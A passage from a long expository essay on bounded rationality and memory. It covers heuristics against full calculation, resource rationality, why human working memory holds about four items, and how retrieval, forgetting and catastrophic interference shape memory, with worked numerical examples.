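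These results refute the claim that more information and computation always improve a prediction. They give much less support to the idea that relying on one reason is best. Most of the data sets were small, and the researchers reduced most cues to yes or no, which stopped regression from using the size of a difference. More powerful calculation could also help. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that, across the 20 data sets, a Bayesian network, which models how the cues depend on one another, was more accurate than take-the-best by no more than three percentage points, but it took days of computing.

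### When heuristics mislead

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had given heuristics a worse reputation in the 1970s. Their research programme, heuristics and biases, studied mental shortcuts through the errors they produce. In a 1973 experiment described by Gigerenzer and Brighton, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but two-thirds of the participants judged first place more common for most of them.

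Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People can think of words that begin with R, such as "road", more easily than words with R in third place, such as "word". If they are right, a mind that could search its whole vocabulary would not make the mistake, so better retrieval and more computation would improve on human judgement.

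The evidence for this explanation is weak. Tversky and Kahneman did not measure how easily words came to mind. In 1998 Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer measured this with a larger set of letters. They recorded how quickly people came up with a first word for each letter and how many words people came up with in a fixed time. Neither measure predicted people's judgements, which roughly followed the true frequencies but were too high for rare cases and too low for common ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton knew of no successful replication of the original result.

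The choice of letters also matters. Most consonants are more common as the first letter of a word, so someone who assumes that about every consonant will usually be right. The five letters in the experiment are exceptions. Choosing exceptions makes sense for studying errors, but the resulting error rate does not measure how well people judge the letters they normally meet.

Another of the programme's explanations, "representativeness" or judgement by similarity, has a different fault. It is too vague to predict what people will expect. After a run of reds at roulette, many people expect black, but after a run of successful shots in basketball, many expect another success. Researchers attributed both of these opposite expectations to representativeness. Take-the-best, by contrast, makes predictions precise enough for a test to show them wrong.

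The two sides still agree on a good deal. Hertwig and Todd note that Tversky and Kahneman themselves called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", while warning that they can cause "severe and systematic errors". Much of the disagreement is about which problems are typical. Human judgement will seem to have much more room for improvement if the problems are chosen because people fail at them than if they are chosen because simple rules succeed. To measure that room fairly, researchers would have to sample problems without choosing them for their results.

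### Giving information less weight

Instead of using all the data at full strength or throwing some of it away, you can give it less weight. In the train example, you could combine the fixed prediction of 8 minutes with the average of your own records. The best weight for the records is 4/(4 + 36/n), where 4 is the squared bias of the fixed prediction and 36/n is the variance of the average over n days. With four days of records, this weight is 31 per cent and the error is 38.8, lower than with either method alone. The error falls to 38 with nine days and 36.8 with 36 days.

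Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, show that familiar heuristics are extreme versions of this kind of mixture. In Bayesian statistics, a prior describes what someone believes before seeing the data, and a stronger prior takes more data to change. Their first model builds on ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

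The first term measures how badly the weighted cues X predict the known answers y. The second penalizes large weights, and θ sets the strength of the prior. Parpart and colleagues also assume that a person already knows which way each cue points. When θ is zero, the model is close to ordinary regression. As θ grows without limit, the weights shrink towards zero but also become equal. Only the relative weights matter when comparing two options, so the model ends up as tallying, which treats every cue alike. A second model, with a prior that suppresses the overlap between cues, leads to take-the-best in the same way.

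Parpart and colleagues tested a range of prior strengths on the same 20 data sets. In the first model, which learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons, an intermediate prior beat both extremes in every data set and at every sample size. Intermediate priors also did best in the second model, which had to learn the direction of each cue. In a separate test on house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but lost after 100.

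These results undermine the strongest claim for heuristics. Gigerenzer and Brighton wrote that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies in such cases even if thinking took no time or effort. That is true only if the complex strategy is poor, such as ordinary regression on a small sample. A mind without those limits would do better to keep all the information and weight it correctly.

The right weight is hard to find because it depends on facts about the environment that a person may not know. Parpart and colleagues could compare many prior strengths by their accuracy on test cases, but someone facing a new problem has to choose one before seeing the answers. The intermediate calculations may also be too demanding for a brain. In that case, heuristics would be approximations that take less computation, much as Tversky and Kahneman supposed. Or people may use intermediate methods that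 only look like heuristics from the outside.

Engineers can use the same idea. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a method that pulls the weights towards a heuristic's answer instead of zero. Its predictions stay close to the heuristic's when there is little data, but can move away when there is more. Psychologists also still use the simple rules as standard points of comparison. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses take-the-best, tallying and a full weighted sum as its baseline theories of how people choose.

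### Counting the cost of thought

Thinking is not free for any real mind. Resource rationality judges a way of thinking by its results minus the cost of the thinking. For a method m,

value(m) = expected payoff from m − cost of computing m

The best method has the highest value after accounting for thinking time, and it may not be the most accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points, a wrong answer earns nothing, and each second of thought subtracts half a point. A heuristic that takes 2 seconds and is right 73 per cent of the time scores 72 points on average, while a calculation that takes 20 seconds and is right 76 per cent of the time scores 66.

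| Computing speed | Value of the heuristic | Value of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| Three times as fast | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| Ten times as fast | 72.9 | 75.0 |

At the original speed, the heuristic is the better choice, although it is less accurate. Above three times that speed, the calculation is better. A slow mind and a fast mind can therefore both be right to use different methods on the same problem, and the fast mind does better overall. But if a correct answer is worth only 10 points, the heuristic is still better at ten times the original speed, by 7.2 points to 6.6.

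Some apparent mistakes look sensible by this standard, but so does almost any behaviour if a theorist is free to assume how much time and effort thinking takes. A convincing explanation has to measure these separately, for example by checking whether people switch methods when they have less time. Saving effort also cannot easily explain the direction of some errors. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, although they expected it to be lighter. Someone saving effort might rely too much on that expectation, but this would make the smaller object feel lighter.

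### Accuracy and coherence

If exact logic takes so much computation, a mind may have to accept some inconsistency to make good decisions. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues in *Accuracy and Coherence* that, beyond some point, changes that make a limited thinker's judgements more accurate often make them less coherent. Coherence here means obeying the rules of logic, probability and consistent choice.

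His example is buying a car. A simple buyer always prefers the cheaper car, however dangerous it is, and compares safety only when the prices are equal. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of one star or less.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The sensible buyer chooses A over B because the prices are close and A is safer, and chooses B over C for the same reason. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so this buyer chooses C over A, which makes the preferences circular. The simple buyer avoids this because choosing the cheaper car always ranks the cars in the same order.

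Thorstad identifies two general causes of incoherence. A mind with many strategies can handle more kinds of problem, but it may apply different strategies to similar cases and reach conflicting answers. More complex thinking also creates new opportunities for inconsistency, such as answering the same question differently when its wording changes. He uses these causes to explain why human beings, the most sophisticated animals, also seem to be the least coherent. Part of the difference may be due to testing, since researchers can't test other animals with reworded questions.

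The trade-off depends on limited resources, as Thorstad acknowledges. A buyer who decides that each safety star is worth $1,000 can subtract $1,000 per star from each car's price. The adjusted prices are $15,000 for A, $16,100 for B and $16,800 for C, which ranks the cars without a circle. But the buyer has to work out what safety is worth in money and apply that figure to every car, which takes more effort as the number of features and cars grows. A mind with more resources could therefore be more accurate and more coherent than a person, although it could not be perfectly coherent about everything it believes.

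### Choosing a method

In Del Giudice and Crespi's account of trade-offs, frugal heuristics sacrifice flexibility for efficiency and robustness. They work well only in environments that suit them. Having several methods restores some flexibility, but the mind then has to choose among them.

What a person remembers sometimes limits which heuristics they can use. Gigerenzer and Brighton imagine a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 betting on a match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. A visitor who has heard only of Roddick can rely on recognition but has no cues for comparing the players. One who knows both cannot use recognition and needs another method.

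People can also learn which method to use. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, which Gigerenzer and colleagues describe, participants used six cues to judge which of two companies was the safer borrower. They received feedback only after the first 24 judgements. The method that gave the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time was take-the-best for one group and a weighted sum of all the cues for the other. Choices that matched take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second, though participants needed practice and made mistakes along the way.

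The errors and effort involved in choosing between methods can cancel the benefit of having more than one. Suppose half of all problems come with little data and half with plenty. After a deduction for computing, a heuristic scores 75 points on the first kind and 70 on the second, while a calculation scores 65 and 80. Either method alone averages 72.5. A mind that always chose the better one would average 77.5, a gain of 5 points. If it chooses wrongly one time in five, it loses 2 of those points. If it loses another 3 to the effort of examining each problem, it does no better than it would with a single method.

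Fully calculating which method to use can take longer than solving the problem, and a mind would then have to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile. At some point it has to stop and rely on a quick rule that is sometimes wrong. Even a very powerful mind would therefore need heuristics, at least for deciding how to think.

These findings do not show that the human mix of heuristics and calculation is best for other minds. The two compete mainly for time, and the studies here give no evidence that skill at one makes a person worse at the other. A mind that needs less time or energy to calculate should calculate more often than people do. Its advantage could be very large in chess or mathematical proof, where chance plays no part and long calculations improve results.

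The advantage would be smaller on noisy problems. With four days of train records, the best possible weighting reduces the error only from 40 to 38.8, because 36 of the 40 comes from day-to-day variation. A better mind could reduce the error further only by finding new information, such as a timetable of engineering works that explains some of the delays. This limit comes from the evidence, so it would remain even if mental abilities did not trade off against each other.

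## Why working memory is small

A person comparing two cities can use only the facts they can hold in working memory, which has room for about four unfamiliar items. If the human mind is close to the best possible compromise, a larger store must have drawbacks that outweigh its uses. Some psychologists think a small store helps people learn. Others think it has no benefit of its own and is a side effect of how brains process information.

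### From seven items to four

The oldest measure of capacity is the digit span. An experimenter reads out digits at a steady pace, the listener repeats them in order, and the lists get longer until the listener fails. Most adults manage about seven. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people reach a similar limit with other material. He counted in chunks, which are groups of items already linked in long-term memory. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are two chunks for someone who knows the FBI and CIA, and six for someone who does not.

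Digit span overstates the capacity of working memory, because people group the digits and silently repeat them. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had offered seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. He collected experiments in which people could not easily group or rehearse the items and found a limit of three to five chunks.

One way to measure the limit is to show someone N coloured squares for a moment, then a blank screen, then one of the squares again. The person says whether its colour has changed. Suppose they remember K of the squares and guess about the rest. Then they detect a change whenever the tested square is one of the K, and their guesses add equally to the hit rate h (the share of real changes they report) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of unchanged squares they report as changed). Subtracting one from the other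 removes the guesses and leaves

K = N(h − f)

Someone who sees eight squares, reports 70 per cent of the changes and raises a false alarm 20 per cent of the time has a capacity of 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4.

However, the measured limit depends on the task. In *Four-sight in Hindsight*, Rensink notes that people seem to hold four items when they look for something that has changed, but only one when they look for something that has not. He also doubts that either limit is the capacity of a single central store.

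The formula assumes that a person either remembers a square or does not. *The dangers of taking capacity limits too literally* (2001) rejects a fixed limit of four items and suggests that people are limited by how precisely they can remember when and where each item appeared. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, discuss a related view that working memory is a resource people can spread over few items or many. In a simple version, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of items. A person who misremembers one colour by 10 degrees on a colour wheel would misremember four colours by 20 degrees each and nine by 30.

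On this view, items in working memory share a limited resource, so holding more of them makes each memory less precise, and beyond about four they become too vague to use. But twice the resource would hold eight items as precisely as people now hold four, so the trade-off does not explain why people have so little of the resource.

### Do small samples reveal connections?

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev proposed that a small working memory helps people notice which things go together. People judging this on the spot can use only the few cases they have in mind, and small samples tend to exaggerate strong correlations. A correlation must lie between -1 and 1, so if the true value is 0.8, a sample can be too high by at most 0.2 but too low by as much as 1.8. Hertwig and Todd explain that a few samples fall far short and many lie slightly above the true value to balance them. This distribution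 becomes more lopsided as the sample gets smaller. In *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations*, Kareev (2000) calculated that samples of about seven are the most likely to exaggerate a strong link between two yes-or-no variables.

Suppose morning clouds correctly predict whether it will rain on 75 per cent of days. Someone who remembers five days has a 63 per cent chance of finding that the prediction held on at least four of them. Someone who remembers ten days has a 53 per cent chance of finding that it held on at least eight. The person with the smaller memory is more likely to see a success rate of 80 per cent or better, and so to notice the connection.

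In 2005 Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected that Kareev had considered only cases in which a real connection exists. A worthless sign, which is right half the time by luck, has a 19 per cent chance of being right on at least four days out of five, but only a 5 per cent chance of being right on at least eight out of ten, so a small memory produces more false alarms. The table shows the chance of accepting the clouds minus the chance of accepting a worthless sign, in percentage points.

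| Success rate required | Five days remembered | Ten days remembered |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 89.6 − 50.0 = 39.6 | 92.2 − 37.7 = 54.5 |
| At least 70% | 63.3 − 18.8 = 44.5 | 77.6 − 17.2 = 60.4 |
| At least 80% | 63.3 − 18.8 = 44.5 | 52.6 − 5.5 = 47.1 |
| 100% | 23.7 − 3.1 = 20.6 | 5.6 − 0.1 = 5.5 |

A smaller memory is better for detecting a correlation only when the observer requires a strong correlation in the sample. Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, also found this pattern when they simulated samples of five and ten from populations with a correlation of either zero or 0.56. Samples of five did better when the simulated observer required a correlation of at least 0.8 or 0.9, and samples of ten did better when the minimum was 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

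Kareev (2005), in *And yet the small-sample effect does hold*, replied that his critics had overlooked the difference between weak and strong correlations, and that the harm done by each kind of mistake justifies his conclusion. An animal that misses the signs of a predator loses more than one that runs from nothing. But an animal with a larger memory can allow for this by lowering its standard for accepting a sign. In the example, someone who remembers ten days and requires a 60 per cent success rate accepts the clouds more often, and worthless signs less often, than someone who remembers five. They could also ignore half of what they remember, so more memory can do harm here only if people use it badly.

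People might use a larger working memory badly. *Through a Narrow Window* (Kareev, Lieberman and Lev, 1997) tested 112 people who opened envelopes of two colours and predicted which of two objects each would contain. Those with a smaller working memory saw the link between colour and object as stronger and predicted more accurately. In another experiment, with 144 people, the researchers controlled sample size, and smaller samples led to better predictions.

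A simpler explanation for the difference between people is that those with small memories more often stick to one answer. If red envelopes contain a coin 75 per cent of the time, someone who always predicts a coin is right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who predicts a coin on only three-quarters of the trials, to match the frequency, is right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of the time. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2006), in *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations*, suspected this explanation and tested it by reversing the link between colour and object halfway through the experiment. If small samples had been responsible, the people with smaller memories should have kept their advantage. Instead they did better than people with larger memories before the change and worse after it.

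This result held only for men. Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp (2005), in *Memory-Related Differences in a Correlation Detection Task in ACT-R*, report the same difference between the sexes in Kareev's data. Cahan and Mor (2007), in *The effect of working memory capacity limitations on the intuitive assessment*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that small memories amplify correlations overall. They calculate that a small capacity strengthens the apparent correlation for some people and weakens it for others, and that the weakening is larger on average.

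Simple habits also stop helping when the pattern to learn is complicated. In *When high working memory capacity is and is not beneficial*, participants predicted quantities that changed along exponential curves. Those with larger working memory capacities seemed to rely more on well-calibrated rules, which made them more accurate where the curves bent sharply.

### Starting small in language

Children learn languages more completely than adults do. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport suggested that children succeed because they remember less. A child who takes in only small pieces of speech can learn accurately what each piece means and build on it, while an adult tries to work out whole phrases at once.

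Jeffrey Elman tested a version of this idea in 1993 with a neural network that read sentences word by word. At each step the network received its own previous state along with the new word, which gave it a memory of earlier words. It needed that memory for sentences such as "the boys who chase the dog run", where "run" has to agree with "boys" rather than the nearer noun "dog". The network failed to learn such rules when it was trained on several thousand sentences of mixed length.

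Hertwig and Todd describe how Elman then restricted the network's memory by clearing it after every three or four words. The network learned the short sentences correctly but could not process the long ones. When Elman extended its memory to five or six words, it learned more sentences by building on the grammar it already had. After further increases, it learned the whole collection. In Elman's view, the early restriction kept the network away from the many false solutions that a complex language allows.

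In 1999, however, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* that networks of this kind could learn similar artificial languages without starting small. When they made the languages more like English by restricting which nouns went with which verbs (in English, dogs bark but ideas do not), a limited memory slowed learning. One plausible reason is that meaning helps a network connect words across a long sentence, but only if the network retains the start of the sentence.

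Newport's observation about children does not settle the matter, because adults differ from children in more than memory. For example, adults already speak another language, and its habits can interfere with learning a new one. Hertwig and Todd add that languages have changed over generations to suit young learners, so a benefit found in language learning may not extend to other subjects.

Even if Elman was right, his result would not explain why adults have a small working memory. His network succeeded because its memory grew, and it needed the full memory to handle the full language. Someone designing a mind on this principle would start with a small memory and enlarge it, perhaps well beyond the human adult's.

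### When items and tasks interfere

Items held in working memory interfere with one another. Letters that sound alike, such as B, D, P and T, are harder to recall than a more varied list. The opportunities for confusion also grow faster than the list, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair independently has a 3 per cent chance of causing a mistake. A person would then remember four items, which form 6 pairs, without confusion 83 per cent of the time, but eight items, which form 28 pairs, only 43 per cent of the time.

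In this model, extra room helps little unless the brain also represents the items more distinctly. If the risk of confusing any given pair fell to 1 per cent, a person would recall eight items without a mix-up 75 per cent of the time. More distinct representations may take more neurons or energy, so interference could explain why a brain with a fixed supply of both has a small store. It gives no reason to expect the same limit in a mind with more neurons or energy.

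Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen apply similar reasoning to whole tasks in *Rationalizing Constraints on the Capacity for Cognitive Control* (2021). Two tasks can share a representation, such as knowledge of colours. Suppose a network needs 100 examples to learn to represent colours and 20 more to connect this representation to each task. Two tasks that share the representation take 140 examples, and two that learn it separately take 240. But if both tasks run at the same time with different colours, the shared part has to represent both colours at once, and each task may receive the wrong one. Tasks with separate representations can run at the same time without this problem.

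A mind that shares what it learns between tasks learns faster, but the tasks can conflict, so it often has to do them one at a time. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "green" in red ink and have to name the ink colour. Reading the word and naming the ink both call up colour words, so "green" interferes with saying "red".

This trade-off is convincing and also applies to artificial networks, but it explains a limit on tasks better than a limit on items, since remembering eight colours is a single task. Practice can also loosen the limit on tasks. An experienced driver can hold a conversation on a quiet road, perhaps because driving has come to use its own pathways. A system with more hardware could share representations while it learns and then build separate pathways for the tasks it most needs to combine.

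### Holding a goal and changing it

Working memory also has to keep some information steady while replacing the rest. Someone driving home should not forget the route every time they see a billboard, but should change it if they hear that a bridge has closed. Musslick and Cohen treat this conflict between stability and flexibility as a reason people cannot focus on one task as intensely as they might like.

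A simple model shows the conflict. At each step, let the memory m move a fraction g of the way towards the latest input x:

new m = (1 − g)m + gx

When g is 0.1, about 5 per cent of the variance of noise in the input reaches the memory, but the memory takes 22 steps to cover 90 per cent of the distance to a new value. When g is 0.5, it takes 4 steps, but 33 per cent of the noise variance reaches the memory.

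A mind can do better than any fixed setting for how easily information enters working memory if it can tell relevant information from distractions, admitting the first and blocking the second. Distractions push out the current goal if it admits new information too readily. If it is too reluctant, the person carries on with a goal that no longer makes sense. Better judgement about relevance would reduce both kinds of mistake.

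This conflict explains distraction and stubbornness well, but it does not explain why the limit is four items. A larger store could hold both the old route and the news of the bridge until the driver decided what to do. It would need more control, because more items would compete to guide the next action, but nobody has shown that this drawback outweighs the benefit at five items or at fifty.

### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

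Chimpanzees, among our closest living relatives, seemed to offer direct evidence that humans had traded memory for something else. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that a young chimpanzee had beaten university students at a memory test. They had taught three mothers and their offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. They then compared the best performer of each generation, a mother named Ai and her son Ayumu, with nine students.

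At the start of each trial, the subject touched a white circle. Five different numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, then appeared in scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The subject had to touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden numerals. A random guess succeeds on average once in 120 attempts. The shortest exposure left too little time to look around the screen.

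National Geographic's *Chimps trump university students at memory task* reports that the students were about 80 per cent accurate at the longest exposure and 40 per cent at the shortest. Ayumu matched them at the longest exposure and stayed at about that level throughout, scoring roughly 79 per cent at 210 milliseconds. Ai scored below the students' average and, like them, did worse as the exposures got shorter.

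Matsuzawa (2021), in *Primate Memory*, attributes the difference to a trade-off between memory and language. He suggests that the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, which lived five to seven million years ago, may have had a memory like Ayumu's, and that humans lost it as they acquired language. A chimpanzee that glimpses an animal in the forest remembers its brown back, black legs and white forehead, while a human labels it an antelope and can tell others about it. Matsuzawa adds that chimpanzees are poor at learning arbitrary symbols. Ai took 57 daily sessions to learn the symbols for eight objects.

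However, the comparison was unfair to the students. Each of them did one session of 50 trials, while each chimpanzee did ten sessions after years of training with numerals. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising the task. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students to do better than Ayumu, according to Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0*. Both samples are small, but they are enough to show that humans can perform this well.

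Matsuzawa still maintains that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on a harder task with all nine numerals. In that task the subject can study the screen until touching the first numeral, and people usually need to study it for ten to twenty seconds. If he is right, Ayumu has an unusual skill, but one chimpanzee cannot establish a difference between species, let alone show that language caused it. Humans and chimpanzees also differ in diet, social life, brain size and many other things that might have affected memory.

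Other evidence suggests that chimpanzees have a smaller working memory than humans. Read and colleagues estimate its capacity at one to three items, about the same as a human child of four or five. In one experiment they review, chimpanzees had to find matching pairs among face-down cards on a screen. They did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four, while people's advantage over chance grew with the number of pairs.

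Nut-cracking provides similar evidence. At Bossou in Guinea, about a quarter of the chimpanzees never learn to put a nut on one stone and hit it with another, though they watch others do it every day. At Taï in Côte d'Ivoire, where exposed tree roots serve as anvils, all of them learn. Read and colleagues infer that some chimpanzees can hold two objects in mind but not three, and that a fixed root does not count toward this limit. The inference is ingenious but indirect, since the two groups may differ in other ways. But if chimpanzees do have a capacity of about two, our ancestors probably gained working memory along with language.

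### Larger stores and better reasoning

People with larger working memories tend to reason better. In 2005 Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed 14 data sets and estimated a correlation of 0.72 between working-memory capacity and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Read and colleagues also cite evidence that working memory at age five predicts school results six years later better than IQ does.

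These findings count against an idea that Hertwig and Todd offer as speculation. They suggest that simple heuristics may have evolved first, because they were fast and reliable, and that working memory grew only as large as those heuristics required. Its small size would then be a result of simple thinking rather than the cause. They point out that people evolved enormous processing power for vision and movement and might have done the same for reasoning, although a larger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder. But if people reasoned almost entirely with simple heuristics, a larger working memory should be little help, and people who have one do considerably better on tests of reasoning.

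A correlation between memory and reasoning scores across people cannot show that a larger working memory has no drawbacks, since some people may have more resources for every ability. The correlation also may not depend on how many items people can hold in memory. Read and colleagues report recent research suggesting that memory and reasoning tests both require control of attention, which keeps a person on the task and blocks distractions.

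Training seemed to offer a better test, because it might enlarge working memory without changing the rest of the person. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practice on a demanding memory task had improved fluid intelligence. People doing the task follow a stream of sounds and positions and say when the latest one matches the one a set number of steps earlier. If the result had held up, it would have been hard to reconcile with the idea that human abilities are already close to their best balance.

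In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled the results of 87 publications on working memory training. Training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with groups that had done some other activity. That comparison matters because people who have just completed weeks of training may expect to do better and try harder.

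Training probably taught people better ways to group and rehearse the material they practised, as memory experts do, without enlarging working memory. They still had room for about four new things. The failure of training to improve reasoning is sometimes taken as a sign that working memory cannot usefully grow, but it would support that conclusion only if training had enlarged working memory.

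## Retrieval, forgetting, and whether to remember or look up

A person can work with far more than four facts if they can retrieve the rest from long-term memory when needed. Davelaar and Raaijmakers describe this retrieval as a search guided by cues, such as a question or a familiar street, that make some memories easier to find than others. The search takes time and sometimes fails. People are less likely to recall any particular word from a long list they studied than from a short one. If each new memory makes the others harder to find, some forgetting may be part of a good compromise.

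### When to stop searching

The psychologist John Anderson treats retrieval as a problem of costs and benefits. In his method, called rational analysis, a researcher works out what behaviour would be best in a given environment and then checks whether people behave that way. Suppose that considering one memory costs C, that finding the right one is worth G, and that p is the chance that a particular memory is the one needed now. The best search begins with the memories that have the highest p and stops when

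C > pG

To follow this rule, a mind needs an estimate of p. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) looked for patterns that could supply one. It used two years of New York Times headlines, recordings of speech to children, and the email Anderson received between 1985 and 1989. A reader has to retrieve the meaning of each word in a headline, and Anderson had to remember something about the sender of each message.

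In all three sources, the chance that an item would turn up again fell quickly after its last appearance and then more and more slowly. For headlines, their results give

odds = 0.142 × d^(−0.73)

where d is the number of days since the word last appeared. A word from yesterday's headlines has a 12 per cent chance of appearing today. The chance is 2.6 per cent after 10 days and 0.5 per cent after 100. If the odds had instead kept falling by the same proportion each day, as in radioactive decay, a word that became this unlikely in 10 days would have had less than one chance in 500 million by day 100.

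Human forgetting follows a curve of the same shape. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler show that a power function, the kind of formula that describes the headlines, fits his results well, while a constant rate of decay does not.

They found two more parallels. People remember things better if they have met them often, and a word that had appeared in the headlines on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20 per cent chance of appearing the next day. People who have met something twice also remember it better in the long run if the two occasions were far apart, but do better on a test soon afterwards if they were close together. Words that had appeared exactly twice in the headlines followed the same pattern.

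The stopping rule and the headline formula together show how long a word is worth keeping within reach.

| Cost of considering a memory | Value of finding the right one | Stop when the chance falls below | Days since last use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 14 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 37 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.5% | 97 |

Failing to recall a word last seen a month ago is therefore sensible when finding it is worth 50 but a mistake when finding it is worth 100. As the last row shows, if considering a memory took a quarter as much effort, the best cut-off would move from 14 days to 97. So human forgetting could be ideal for a mind that searches as slowly as ours but excessive for a faster one.

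The match between memory and environment is also looser than it first appears. The exponent for Ebbinghaus's forgetting was 0.126, against 0.73 for the headlines, so the two curves have the same shape but fall at different rates, though Anderson and Schooler had not predicted equal rates. But averaging over many items that each fade at their own constant rate can also produce curves of this shape, and this might happen in both headlines and memory for unrelated reasons. Anderson and Schooler accept that the resemblance could be accidental, though they believe that the environment shaped memory. If they are right, people give priority to roughly the right memories, which is good evidence that the search is well organised but doesn't show whether it could be faster or more reliable.

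### The fan effect

In 1974 Anderson taught people sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" and then timed how quickly they recognised them. Some characters and places appeared in one sentence, others in two or three. People took about 1.1 seconds when the character and the place each appeared once, and nearly 1.4 seconds when each appeared three times. Each fact added to a shared idea slows recognition of the others. Psychologists call this the fan effect because the facts fan out from that idea.

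Anderson's explanation is that thinking of the hippie activates every fact linked to him, and that the total activation is limited. With more facts, each receives less and takes longer to retrieve. If the character appears in m sentences and the place in n, a formula of the kind he later used comes close to his results:

seconds = 0.85 + 0.25 × (m × n)^(1/3)

This gives 1.10 seconds for one sentence each, 1.37 for three, and 2.0 for ten, so a hundredfold increase in m × n less than doubles the time.

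The fan effect also makes sense in terms of need. If someone knows one fact about the hippie, they will very likely need that fact when he is mentioned. If they know three, each is about a third as likely to be needed.

Learning more facts about something does not always slow retrieval. If it did, experts would be the slowest people to answer questions about their own subject. In 1978 Edward Smith, Nancy Adams and Dennis Schorr taught participants, for example, that Marty broke the bottle and that Marty did not delay the trip. A third, unrelated fact slowed people down, but learning that Marty had been chosen to christen the ship did not, because it connected the other two. Two years later Lynne Reder and Anderson found that people were quick because they could judge whether a sentence fitted the theme without retrieving the sentence itself. When the false sentences fitted the theme too,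 the fan effect came back. Organised knowledge lets people answer many questions by inference, but it helps much less when they need an exact detail.

### Separate and shared storage

A memory system can avoid confusing two facts by storing them separately, but then what it learns about one does not help with the other. Suppose a simple network predicts whether a bird can fly by adding two numbers, one for birds in general and one for the species. A total of 1 means the bird flies, −1 means it does not, and 0 favours neither answer. After each mistake, training changes both numbers by the same amount.

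When the network has learned that robins, canaries and sparrows fly, the number for birds is 0.75 and the number for each of the three species is 0.25. The network will therefore guess that an unfamiliar bird flies. If the next lessons are all about penguins, training lowers the numbers for birds and penguins by 0.875 each. The penguin total is now correct, but the robin total has dropped from 1 to 0.125.

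| Method | Robin | Penguin | Unfamiliar bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shared storage, before penguins | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shared storage, after lessons on penguins alone | 0.125 | −1 | −0.125 |
| Shared storage, after mixed lessons on all four birds | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this problem can be. They taught a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. Children who learn to add two do not forget how to add one, but the network lost the first set of sums almost completely as it learned the second. Researchers call this catastrophic interference.

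Mixed lessons solve the problem, as the last row of the table shows, but they are slow and require access to the old examples. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves it with two "complementary learning systems". The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, with little overlap between them. The cortex learns slowly and uses shared storage, which lets it generalise. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences among older ones, giving the cortex something like mixed lessons.

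This theory explains a well-known pattern of amnesia. After surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides in 1953, he could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he kept his language and much of what he had learned long before. Recordings from rats support the idea of reactivation, since hippocampal cells that fire together while a rat explores tend to fire together again when it sleeps. But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats to associate flavours with places in an arena. Once the rats knew the layout, they learned new pairs in a single session and still remembered them even when they lost the hippocampus two days later. New facts that fit existing knowledge seem to need little mixing, perhaps because they require few changes to what the cortex already stores.

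Keeping details conflicts with generalising in any system that puts everything into one shared store. This is one of the clearest trade-offs in memory, but the brain largely avoids it by using extra tissue and time. A mind with more of both could keep more details without generalising any worse.

### Does remembering more harm thought?

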